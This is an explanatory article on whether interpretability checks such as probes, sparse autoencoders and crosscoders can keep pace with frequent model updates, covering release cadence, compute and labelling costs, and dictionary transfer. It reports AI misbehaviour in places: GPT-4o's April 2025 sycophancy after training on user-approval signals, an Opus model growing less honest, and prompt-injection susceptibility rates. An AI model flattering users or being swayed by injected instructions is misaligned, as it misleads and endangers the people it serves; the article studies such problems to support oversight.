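# Can interpretability checks keep pace with frequent updates to deployed AI models?

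## What changes when a deployed assistant is updated, and how often does it happen?

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a large language model that a company runs on its own computers, with instructions and settings it chooses. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. What it does with each token depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and the calculations that use them, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the answers. Looking inside is useful because a model may answer well in every test and still have a tendency that no test question brought out. But the work is slow, and researchers often build their tools for one fixed copy of a model, while companies keep changing what they serve.

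### Four kinds of update

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. The version of an assistant that people use in an app combines a checkpoint with a system prompt (text that the company places before every conversation to steer the model) and serving settings, such as the amount of randomness in the choice of each token. An update can change any of these.

The largest change is a newly pretrained model. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. That requires a second stage, post-training, which a company can repeat on a base model it already has.

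OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. The base model first trains on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts shapes the model's behaviour. For a routine update, engineers often test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them into one new model.

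New pretraining and new post-training both change a model's weights, but they pose different problems for inspection. Two checkpoints that come from the same base model share most of their training history, which gives some reason to expect that a concept sits in roughly the same place in both. There is no such reason with two separately pretrained models, which may even differ in size. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of update has happened. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a dated log of changes to its developer service, list each new Claude model's capabilities and usually its price, but not which model it was built from. Occasionally there is a hint, as when Claude Opus 4.7 brought a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the same text began to produce roughly 30 per cent more tokens than it did for earlier models. That is a deeper change than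 an adjustment of style, but it does not settle whether Anthropic pretrained the model from scratch.

Changing an assistant's system prompt does not change the model's weights. Anthropic periodically revises the prompt for its own apps, according to its *System prompts* page, but these revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other firms build on its models. One checkpoint can therefore underlie quite different versions of the assistant on the same day. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one of the versions of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search off.

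Developers sometimes change the prompts of models already on sale, and some of these changes are small. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about these systems, recorded one from 19 November 2025, when Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both then several weeks old, telling Claude that it need not apologise to someone who insults it. It is probably more common for the prompt and weights to change together. Willison (2026) compared the app prompts of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 line by line and found, among other differences, a new name for the developer platform and a browsing agent added to the list of Claude's tools. Any difference in Claude's behaviour after such a launch reflects both changes at once, and since a prompt alone can cause an incident, it is not safe to attribute every difference to the weights.

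Serving settings are the least visible of the four. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. This setting limits each choice of token to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to that share, so the same weights began to produce very slightly different text. In November 2026 the company added a watermark to text from Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which had been out for five to nine months. A setting can also determine which checkpoint answers. Safety classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5, and developers can choose to have refused requests rerun on another model.

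### The pace of releases

Opus is Anthropic's line of large general-purpose models, and its launch dates in the log make a clean series.

| Model | Launch | Days since the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
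| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The gaps between Opus releases average 86 days up to Opus 4.6, and the four after it average 57. No successor to Opus 5.5 seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. Anthropic's log lists none up to 9 November, and neither does TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog roundup of that month's launches and so a weaker source. On 10 November, Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company still recommended Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most work. If there was no successor, Opus 5.5 had been the latest Opus model for 69 days on 30 November, about as long as Opus 4.6 was.

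Counting only Opus releases understates how often new models need checking, because Anthropic also sells the smaller Haiku and Sonnet and, since June 2026, the more capable Fable. Across all lines, the log lists model launches on thirteen days between 5 February and 9 November 2026, or about one every 23 days. Four of those days fell between 1 September and 7 October. A new name doesn't always mean a new checkpoint, though. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified, and TecAdmin describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so one inspection of the weights would cover both.

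The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, attributes the shorter gaps between releases mostly to companies shipping small advances that they would once have skipped. Opus 4.8 arrived six weeks after its predecessor with a 244-page system card (the developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests), and the blogger calls the upgrade incremental. Incremental updates can still change important behaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on business dealings with adversarial agents, found that this made the model less honest, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8. The newer model was more honest but also easier to fool with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The blogger gives rates of 0.26 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.07 per cent for Opus 4.7, with much worse results when the model operates a computer. The blogger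 strongly suspects that dropping the training made the model easier to fool, which is a plausible guess.

Anthropic's next newly pretrained model may take longer to arrive. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), the company has postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, so that it can first improve the protection of its weights and its alignment standards. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as precautionary. It affects only new pretraining, so Anthropic could still post-train its existing base models again in the meantime.

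OpenAI releases models at a similar pace. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list the release of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, and a TecAdmin roundup lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol 22 days later, on 17 November. The same roundup lists three Gemini 4 launches by Google between 10 and 18 November. OpenAI also changes models without renaming them. On 10 February 2026, it announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in ChatGPT and the API, that made the model's tone more measured. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training, between the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the start of May 2025, or roughly one every ten weeks. A researcher reporting a finding about "GPT-4o" during that year would therefore have had to specify the version.

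Old checkpoints stay available after a new one launches. Anthropic kept Opus 4 on its API for almost thirteen months and Opus 4.1 for exactly a year. According to its log, six Opus models, from 4.5 to 5.5, still seem to have been available in early November 2026. An inspection tool built for Opus 4.6 therefore remains somewhat useful long after Opus 4.7 arrives, but a company that wants to cover every model it serves has to maintain tools for several checkpoints at once.

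### One update cycle: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its routine updates in unusual detail because the update went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The cause was in post-training, where OpenAI had combined several candidate improvements, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy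 in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter post, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The memory feature made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The model had been through a full round of checks. OpenAI staff ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers talked to it in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For models at the frontier of capability, OpenAI adds tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and red teaming, in which people attack the model on purpose. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number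 of users and comparing ratings and patterns of use.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the offline and A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

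The A/B test appears to have been the deciding check. It measured user approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to seek, so it could hardly have revealed the problem. Every check on OpenAI's list examined what the model wrote or how people reacted to it, and none covered its internals. One argument for inspecting internals is that comparing those of the old and new checkpoints could have revealed the change.

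Undoing the update took longer than making it. OpenAI monitored early usage for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the quickest fix available. On Monday it began restoring the earlier checkpoint, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman said on 29 April that free users were back on the earlier model and that paying users would follow later that day. In under a week, people using "GPT-4o" had talked to at least three versions: the old one, the new checkpoint, and the new checkpoint with an emergency system prompt.

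OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for sycophancy, try out some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively announced this one. It also said it had learned that no launch is small. The promised measures all improve the testing of behaviour, but none involves inspecting the model's internals.

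### What an inspection tool holds on to

Such an inspection would start from the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, or stage of calculation. In a large model each list has thousands of entries. For simplicity, suppose a model's lists have only two, and the activation is (1, 2) at one token in a reply that overpraises a user's mediocre poem.

Researchers usually assume that a concept the model represents, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The larger an activation's component along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If the direction for flattery is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation at a token is (1, 2), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the amount of flattery at that token, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

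Researchers who know which property they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that detects that one property. They collect flattering and harmless replies, label them, record the activations, and train the classifier to find a threshold and the direction that best separates the two groups. With the direction above and a threshold of 1.5, the token scores 2.2, so the probe fires. A probe is quick to use and takes little compute, but it misses anything that nobody thought to label.

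A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels in advance. It is a small network that trains on activations from a large amount of text and learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large list, called its dictionary. The entries are called latents rather than features because an entry may not match a feature that the model uses. Suppose a toy SAE has three latents, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and can use only one per token. On the activation (1, 2), the latents score 1, 2 and 2.2, so the SAE picks C and rewrites the activation as 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 0.16 against a squared length of 5, or about 3 per cent. The usual measure of how much a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where lower is better. It is the total squared error over many tokens divided by the total squared distance of the activations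 from their average.

At this stage, no one knows what the latents mean. A person or another model has to read the passages where each latent is active and name it, and a real dictionary can hold millions of latents. Suppose A is named "French text", B "computer code" and C "flattery".

Now the company post-trains the model again, and the same token in the same reply produces the activation (2, 0.2). This shift is invented, and a modest update need not cause one so large, but it makes the possible failures easy to see. The old probe computes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.36, which is below its threshold, so it does not fire even though the reply flatters as much as before. In the old SAE the three latents score 2, 0.2 and 1.36. Latent A scores highest, so the SAE rewrites the activation as (2, 0), with an error of only 1 per cent. That error is lower than on the old checkpoint, but the SAE now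 labels the activation as French. A low FVU after an update is therefore weak evidence that the old labels still hold.

A crosscoder avoids this by training on both checkpoints at once with one shared dictionary. Each latent has a single strength at a given token and two directions, one for each checkpoint. The flattery latent might have the direction (0.6, 0.8) for the old checkpoint and (1, 0.1) for the new one. At a strength of 2 it gives (1.2, 1.6) and (2, 0.2), close to both activations, so the concept keeps one entry and one label even though its direction has changed. If a latent's direction is close to zero only for the new checkpoint, the update may have removed something, and if it is close to zero only for the old checkpoint, the update may have added something. This makes crosscoders useful for model diffing, which studies a model by comparing it with another, usually its predecessor.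 However, a new crosscoder has to be trained for every pair of checkpoints. A new tokenizer like that of Opus 4.7 makes this harder because it splits the same sentence into different tokens, so the two sets of activations do not line up one to one.

A probe or an SAE fits the activations of one checkpoint, so it isn't guaranteed to work on the next. How far a real update moves a model's features has to be measured, and the answer may well differ between a light round of post-training and a newly pretrained model. Between February and September 2026, a new Opus checkpoint followed the previous one within six to ten weeks.

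## What does it cost to train a sparse autoencoder on a new checkpoint?

An SAE is trained on the activations of one checkpoint, so the most direct way for a company to keep up with its updates is to train a new SAE each time. This involves running the new checkpoint over a large body of text, recording its activations, training the SAE on them, naming the latents, and checking the names. A short calculation gives a fair estimate of the computing cost of recording and training. Naming and checking also take human judgement, and that cost is harder to estimate.

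### The arithmetic of one dictionary

Computation is usually measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. When a model reads a token, each weight it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P active parameters performs about 2P operations per token, or 2PN for N tokens. P counts only active parameters because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any given token. The estimate is somewhat high if the SAE covers a middle layer, since the later layers don't need to run.

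The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder depends on the number of latents in its dictionary, M, and the number of entries in each activation, d. The autoencoder consists mainly of two grids of M × d weights. The encoder compares an activation with every latent to work out how strongly each is present. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Each grid takes 2Md operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the forward pass takes 4Md. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as many, 8Md, because it carries the error back through the grids and also calculates a correction for every weight. The total is 12Md operations per token, or 12MdN for N tokens.

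An efficient program can use less computation. Typically no more than a few hundred latents are active on a token, so nearly all of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI avoids them with sparse kernels, which are routines that skip the inactive latents. Only the encoder's forward pass still needs the full 2Md, because it has to check every latent, so the saving can approach a factor of six.

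To apply the formula, suppose the company's model has 10¹¹ active parameters and activations 8,192 entries wide. The company trains a dictionary of 2²⁰ latents (about a million) for one layer, using 8 billion tokens and no sparse kernels.

| Job | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | 2 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Train the dictionary | 12 × 2²⁰ × 8,192 × 8 × 10⁹ | 0.8 × 10²¹ |
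| Total | | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

If training the model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also an assumption, training the sparse autoencoder adds about 0.0005 per cent to that total.

To convert this to time, suppose that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of this work, can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and half that in practice. Half is realistic for well-written code. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports 50.8 per cent for an SAE training run on Google's own AI chips. The job then takes about 1,350 GPU-hours, or 21 hours on 64 GPUs, and costs about $4,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The most debatable input is the number of tokens. *Gemma Scope* used 16 billion for dictionaries of this size, which would double both the time and the cost.

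### Many dictionaries: the Gemma Scope suites

The computing required rises quickly when researchers want more than one SAE. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of small models whose weights anyone can download. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Training them took over 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20,000 terabytes) of activations to disk.

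That share is some 40,000 times the 0.0005 per cent in the hypothetical case. Most of the gap comes from the comparison with GPT-3, a 2020 model that took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train on the usual estimate, about 1,600 times fewer than the hypothetical model. The rest comes from the number of SAEs in Gemma Scope, which brought its total to at least 6 × 10²² operations, about 25 times as many as the single SAE. Gemma Scope covers three places in every layer of two models, one with 26 layers and one with 42, for a total of 204 places. Each place has SAEs of two sizes, trained at several settings for how many latents may be active at once, so the release contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

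Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight chips. At that speed, training one dictionary on 8 billion tokens takes about two million batches, or just over 24 hours. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because the batches have to run one after another, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. A company with enough chips can still train many dictionaries on the same day.

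At one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations for 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes, and training an SAE requires reading them at more than a gibibyte per second. The team stored them anyway because keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. The saving depends on reusing the same activations to train many SAEs. After an update, the stored activations come from the old checkpoint, so the company has to pay to collect them again. It may want to train on conversations as well as web text, in which case the new checkpoint has to write the replies before anyone can record their activations.

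*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and explained how training compute grows with the number of layers covered. With a separate dictionary for each layer, twice as many layers need twice as much training. But a model may spread one concept over several layers, and a single dictionary for all of them can capture it as one latent. In the paper's multi-layer designs, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, so the decoder needs a block of weights for each such pair of layers. Four layers make 10 pairs and 40 layers make 820, so both the weights and the operations grow roughly with the square of the number of layers.

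Sparse kernels bring the growth in operations back to about linear. The weights still have to fit in memory, so the team split them across many chips. Even then, it found that multi-layer dictionaries needed much more computing resources than single-layer ones. It trained crosscoders on only four layers of each model, and trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

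Single-layer dictionaries for a whole frontier model seem to need relatively little compute. If the hypothetical model has 60 layers, with three places in each, 180 dictionaries take about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, because one pass over the text supplies activations for every layer. This is 0.03 per cent of the training run's compute, or about 83,000 GPU-hours, which a thousand GPUs could finish in three and a half days. Storing all the activations would take about 42 pebibytes.

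### Would finding every feature cost more than training the model?

Anthropic made a much more pessimistic estimate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic was then selling. They wrote that getting all the features in all layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models".

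The statement depends on a guess about how many features there are. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, but they had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had found everything. There were signs of missing features, since the dictionaries could account for as little as 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were also dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The statement also depends on the training methods of the time, and they said that the field had to find much more efficient ones.

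In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens and keeping dead latents to 7 per cent. They found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grows roughly as M to the power 0.65, where M is the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to M times the number of tokens, so an autoencoder with ten times as many latents needs about 45 times as much compute. If 8 billion tokens are enough for one million latents, this rule predicts 48 billion for 16 million, which is close to the 40 billion OpenAI used.

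If "orders of magnitude" means 100 times Anthropic's largest dictionary, the new dictionary would have 3.4 billion latents. For the hypothetical model, the rule gives about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for a single layer, as much as training the model took. Sixty layers would take as much compute as 60 training runs, or 10 with sparse kernels. If the dictionary needs to be only ten times larger than Anthropic's, the 60 layers would take about 1.3 training runs without sparse kernels and 0.2 with them. Anthropic's statement therefore still holds after the later efficiency gains if the shortfall is near a hundredfold, but may well be wrong if it is near tenfold, and nobody knows which is closer.

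Three findings in the OpenAI paper suggest that these figures are too low. The power of 0.65 cannot hold indefinitely, because each latent in a huge dictionary would then have almost no tokens to learn from. Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. And even 16 million latents left out a lot, since when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

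*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares training budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens and reports that the gains shrink as the budget grows. It also warns that sparse autoencoders that work equally well need not contain the same latents. This is a problem for a company that retrains from scratch after every update, since some latents may change because of the new training run rather than the new checkpoint.

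But a check before a release doesn't need every feature. Anthropic's smallest dictionary, which had about a million latents, included a latent for sycophantic praise. When the team set this latent to five times its highest normal strength, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". A dictionary of that size might have been enough to show something about an update like the sycophantic one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, because a small one has too few latents to include them.

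### One dictionary for two checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the problem of unmatched latents, but it needs activations from both checkpoints and a separate encoder and decoder for each, so the formula doubles to 4PN + 24MdN. For the hypothetical model, that is about 2,700 GPU-hours. A company that kept the old checkpoint's activations and reused the same text could save about a third of those hours.

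*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reports training times for crosscoders on small models. The paper compares pretraining snapshots of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each, to study when language models learn grammar, particularly subject-verb agreement. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, covered the middle layer and trained on 400 million tokens. On a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, training took about 6 hours for two snapshots and closer to 12 for three.

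The crosscoders showed latents appearing, persisting and vanishing during pretraining. In Pythia, early latents responded to fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists", while some later ones responded to plural nouns for people or to nouns formed from verbs. The reconstructions raised the models' prediction error only slightly in most cases, but more for the latest Pythia snapshot. The snapshots in each comparison came from one training run and shared a tokenizer, so comparing them is easier than comparing two separately pretrained models.

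The six-hour training time also gives a check on the hardware assumption. The formula gives 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations for the two-snapshot crosscoder, which the hypothetical GPU would finish in about one hour. An older chip probably explains part of the difference, and small research jobs seldom run at full efficiency. If training the million-latent SAE were slower by the same factor, it would take about 7,500 GPU-hours instead of 1,350 and cost around $23,000. In another academic project, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an SAE for a language model took about 24 hours to train on one A100 and 10 minutes to evaluate.

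### Naming a million latents

The latents in a newly trained sparse autoencoder have no labels. If a person needed five minutes to read the passages on which a latent fires and name it, labeling a million latents would take about 83,000 hours, or nearly fifty working years. Researchers therefore have language models do most of the reading.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run a sparse autoencoder over 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they then show Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a short description of the latent. They estimate that this costs $200 for a million latents.

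A description may be wrong, so the pipeline also scores it. In detection, a model reads the description and picks out the passages that should make the latent fire from a mixed set. In fuzzing, a stricter test, particular tokens are marked and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. A description that fits the tokens but ignores their context can pass fuzzing and still do badly on detection, so using both tests is more informative than using either alone. Both take much less compute than the older method, simulation, in which a model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token.

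Cheap labelling doesn't cover every latent. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, about 15 per cent of the latents never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1 and 15 per cent. A safety team may care most about latents that seldom fire on ordinary text, such as one for planning a deception, so it would have to choose text likely to make them fire. The choice of examples also affects the descriptions. Those based only on the passages where a latent fires most strongly tend to be clear but too narrow, while those based on its whole range can be too vague to use.

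More careful methods cost more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which proposes a description of a latent, writes test passages, checks whether the latent fires on them, gets criticism from a language model and revises the description. Four rounds take 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent, 34 times as many as a single description, though the comparison covered only 26 latents. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) gives a price that includes both describing and evaluating a latent. The highest price is for a model outside language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports $28.76 for judging 141 latents in an SAE for Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures.

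| Method | Price per latent | Price for 2²⁰ latents |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, one description | $0.0002 | $210 |
| InterpAgent with a small model | $0.006 | $6,300 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | $0.0235 | $24,600 |
| InterpAgent with a frontier model (projected) | under $0.13 | under $137,000 |
| Boltz-1 latents | $0.20 | $214,000 |

The last column assumes that each price holds at a million latents, a scale none of the experiments tried. Prices also depend on the latents being judged. In the Boltz-1 work, an early estimate understated the length of the judging model's output by a factor of 2.2 because it was based on clear latents, for which the model writes short outputs. Most of the set was ambiguous latents, for which the model's output runs to its length limit.

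At the middle price, labelling one dictionary costs at least as much as training it, and labelling all 180 for the hypothetical model costs about $4.4 million, compared with $250,000 for the GPU-hours. Labelling fewer latents would reduce the cost. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* finds an average of 4,188 active latents per prompt in a small Llama model, counting repeats, and describes at most 100 of them, which lowers the cost per prompt from about $98 to $2.35. The Boltz-1 researchers judged only latents that reappeared in independently trained dictionaries. This cut the cost per interpretable latent from $1.69 to $0.33, but they found 9 such latents, compared with 17 in the full search, and the extra dictionaries also cost money. After an update, a company could compare the new version with the old one and label only the latents identified by that comparison.

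### Checking the names

Some checks are automatic and fast. Lieberum and colleagues measured how well their SAEs reconstruct activations, and how much the reconstruction errors worsen the model's predictions, on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens. That is about two million tokens, compared with the eight billion used for training. But these measurements cannot show whether a latent named "flattery" tracks flattery. Lieberum and colleagues noted that researchers had no agreed measure of the quality of an SAE or its latents, and McDougall and colleagues reported the same a year later.

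Stronger evidence requires experiments on individual latents. To test whether a concept is present when its latent fires, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four chosen latents, and they checked some of the ratings by hand. To test whether changing a latent changes what the model writes, they forced latents up or down and read the results. They had more trouble measuring whether a latent fires every time its concept appears, which a team would need to know before treating an inactive latent as reassuring. They also warned that the existence of a latent for lying, for example, does not mean that the model lies. A person still has to find out when it fires and what effect it has.

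All of this takes people with scarce skills, but papers report GPU-hours far more often than staff time. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet gives a rough idea of how long it takes. The company released the model on 4 March 2024, and its interpretability team, then 18 people, published its results on 21 May, 78 days later. Every gap between Opus launches since the start of 2026 has been shorter than that. The comparison is harsh because the team was doing this at scale for the first time and studied much more than a release check would need. A second attempt should go faster, with the software already built and perhaps an old dictionary as a warm start.

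For the hypothetical model, collecting activations and training a dictionary would take roughly a day or two on 64 GPUs, or about five days at the lower efficiency that Bayazit and colleagues' running times imply. Labelling requests can run in parallel, so spending more money can shorten that step. If the comparison then leaves 500 latents to examine closely, and each takes a researcher an hour, a team of four would need about three weeks. The number of latents and the time for each are guesses, but checking would remain the longest step even if the researchers worked twice as fast.

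Computing is therefore the limit only for a company that wants nearly every feature in every layer. For one or a few dictionaries per checkpoint, the limit is the number of latents that a person has to examine. Such a team could have finished a check of this size in the 42 days between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 if it had the final checkpoint near the start of that period. A company that settles on the final weights a week before launch would have time to train and label the dictionary, but not to do the three weeks of checking.

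## Can a sparse autoencoder trained on one version be reused on the next?

When a company updates its assistant, it may already have a dictionary that fits the previous checkpoint. It can run that dictionary unchanged on the new checkpoint's activations, use its weights as a warm start and train briefly on the new activations, or start again from random weights, which takes about 1,350 GPU-hours for the hypothetical model above. Reuse would save some computing, but it could save more labour, because people and models have already named and checked the old dictionary's latents, whereas a new dictionary has a million unnamed ones. The labour saved depends on whether the old names are still accurate for the new checkpoint.

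### How to test an old dictionary

The quickest test compares the old dictionary's FVU on the new activations with its FVU on the old ones. A rise doesn't prove that the dictionary is out of date, because the new activations may be harder for any dictionary to reconstruct. Some studies therefore also train a dictionary on the new model to see what FVU is achievable.

Researchers also count how many latents are active per token, called L0. If the count rises after an update, the dictionary may be combining several latents to approximate a direction it has no good entry for. Some SAEs always use a fixed number of latents per token, so this test doesn't work on them.

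Neither number measures how much the errors matter to the model. To measure that, researchers run the model on the dictionary's reconstructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and see how much its loss (its error in predicting the next token) rises. They often compare this rise with the one caused by replacing the activations with zeros, which can make a dictionary look better than it is. In one test on Mistral-7B, a small open model, the loss was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with zeros. A dictionary that raised the loss to 1.90 would have recovered 98 per cent of the difference, but a rise of 0.2 is a substantial drop in quality for a language model.

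Sparse probing is a better test of whether latents have kept their meanings. Researchers take text labelled for some property, choose the few latents that best predict the label, and train a classifier on those alone. If the property was tracked by one latent and is now spread across fifty, this classifier gets worse, even though one using every latent may do as well as before. A company could also repeat the detection test on the new checkpoint with the old descriptions.

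### From a base model to its assistant

Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with the chat model its developer post-trained from it. That change is probably bigger than a routine update, which starts from a model that is already an assistant.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of three small models, then tested each SAE on the other version. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss only slightly more than the chat model's own SAE did, though on Mistral it used more latents per token.

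However, the SAEs failed on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text or the first line break. These were under 1 per cent of tokens, but the errors were large enough to distort the averages, so the team excluded them from most tests. The SAEs also failed to transfer on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base model's.

A course project from the same period, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, suggests a way to predict such failures. It measured the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of models, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. A version of Mistral-7B trained further on mathematics had an average similarity of 0.96 to its base model, and the base SAE worked reasonably well on it. For a version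 of Gemma 2B trained to write Python, the similarity was 0.67 and the base SAE did badly. This check takes little compute, but two cases are too few to set a threshold.

The broadest test is *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. It measured the effects of new text and new weights separately. Switching from web text to conversations on the same model raised the FVU by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3 per cent. The old SAEs were about 9 per cent worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. A company whose old SAE had already been trained on conversations should therefore lose less accuracy at the next update than these totals suggest.

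But the old SAEs described the chat models quite differently from the base models. At 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Each SAE used 100 latents per token, and the overlap at these tokens implies that only about 18 to 67 of them were the same for both models. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They think post-training mostly changes when existing latents fire and adds few new concepts.

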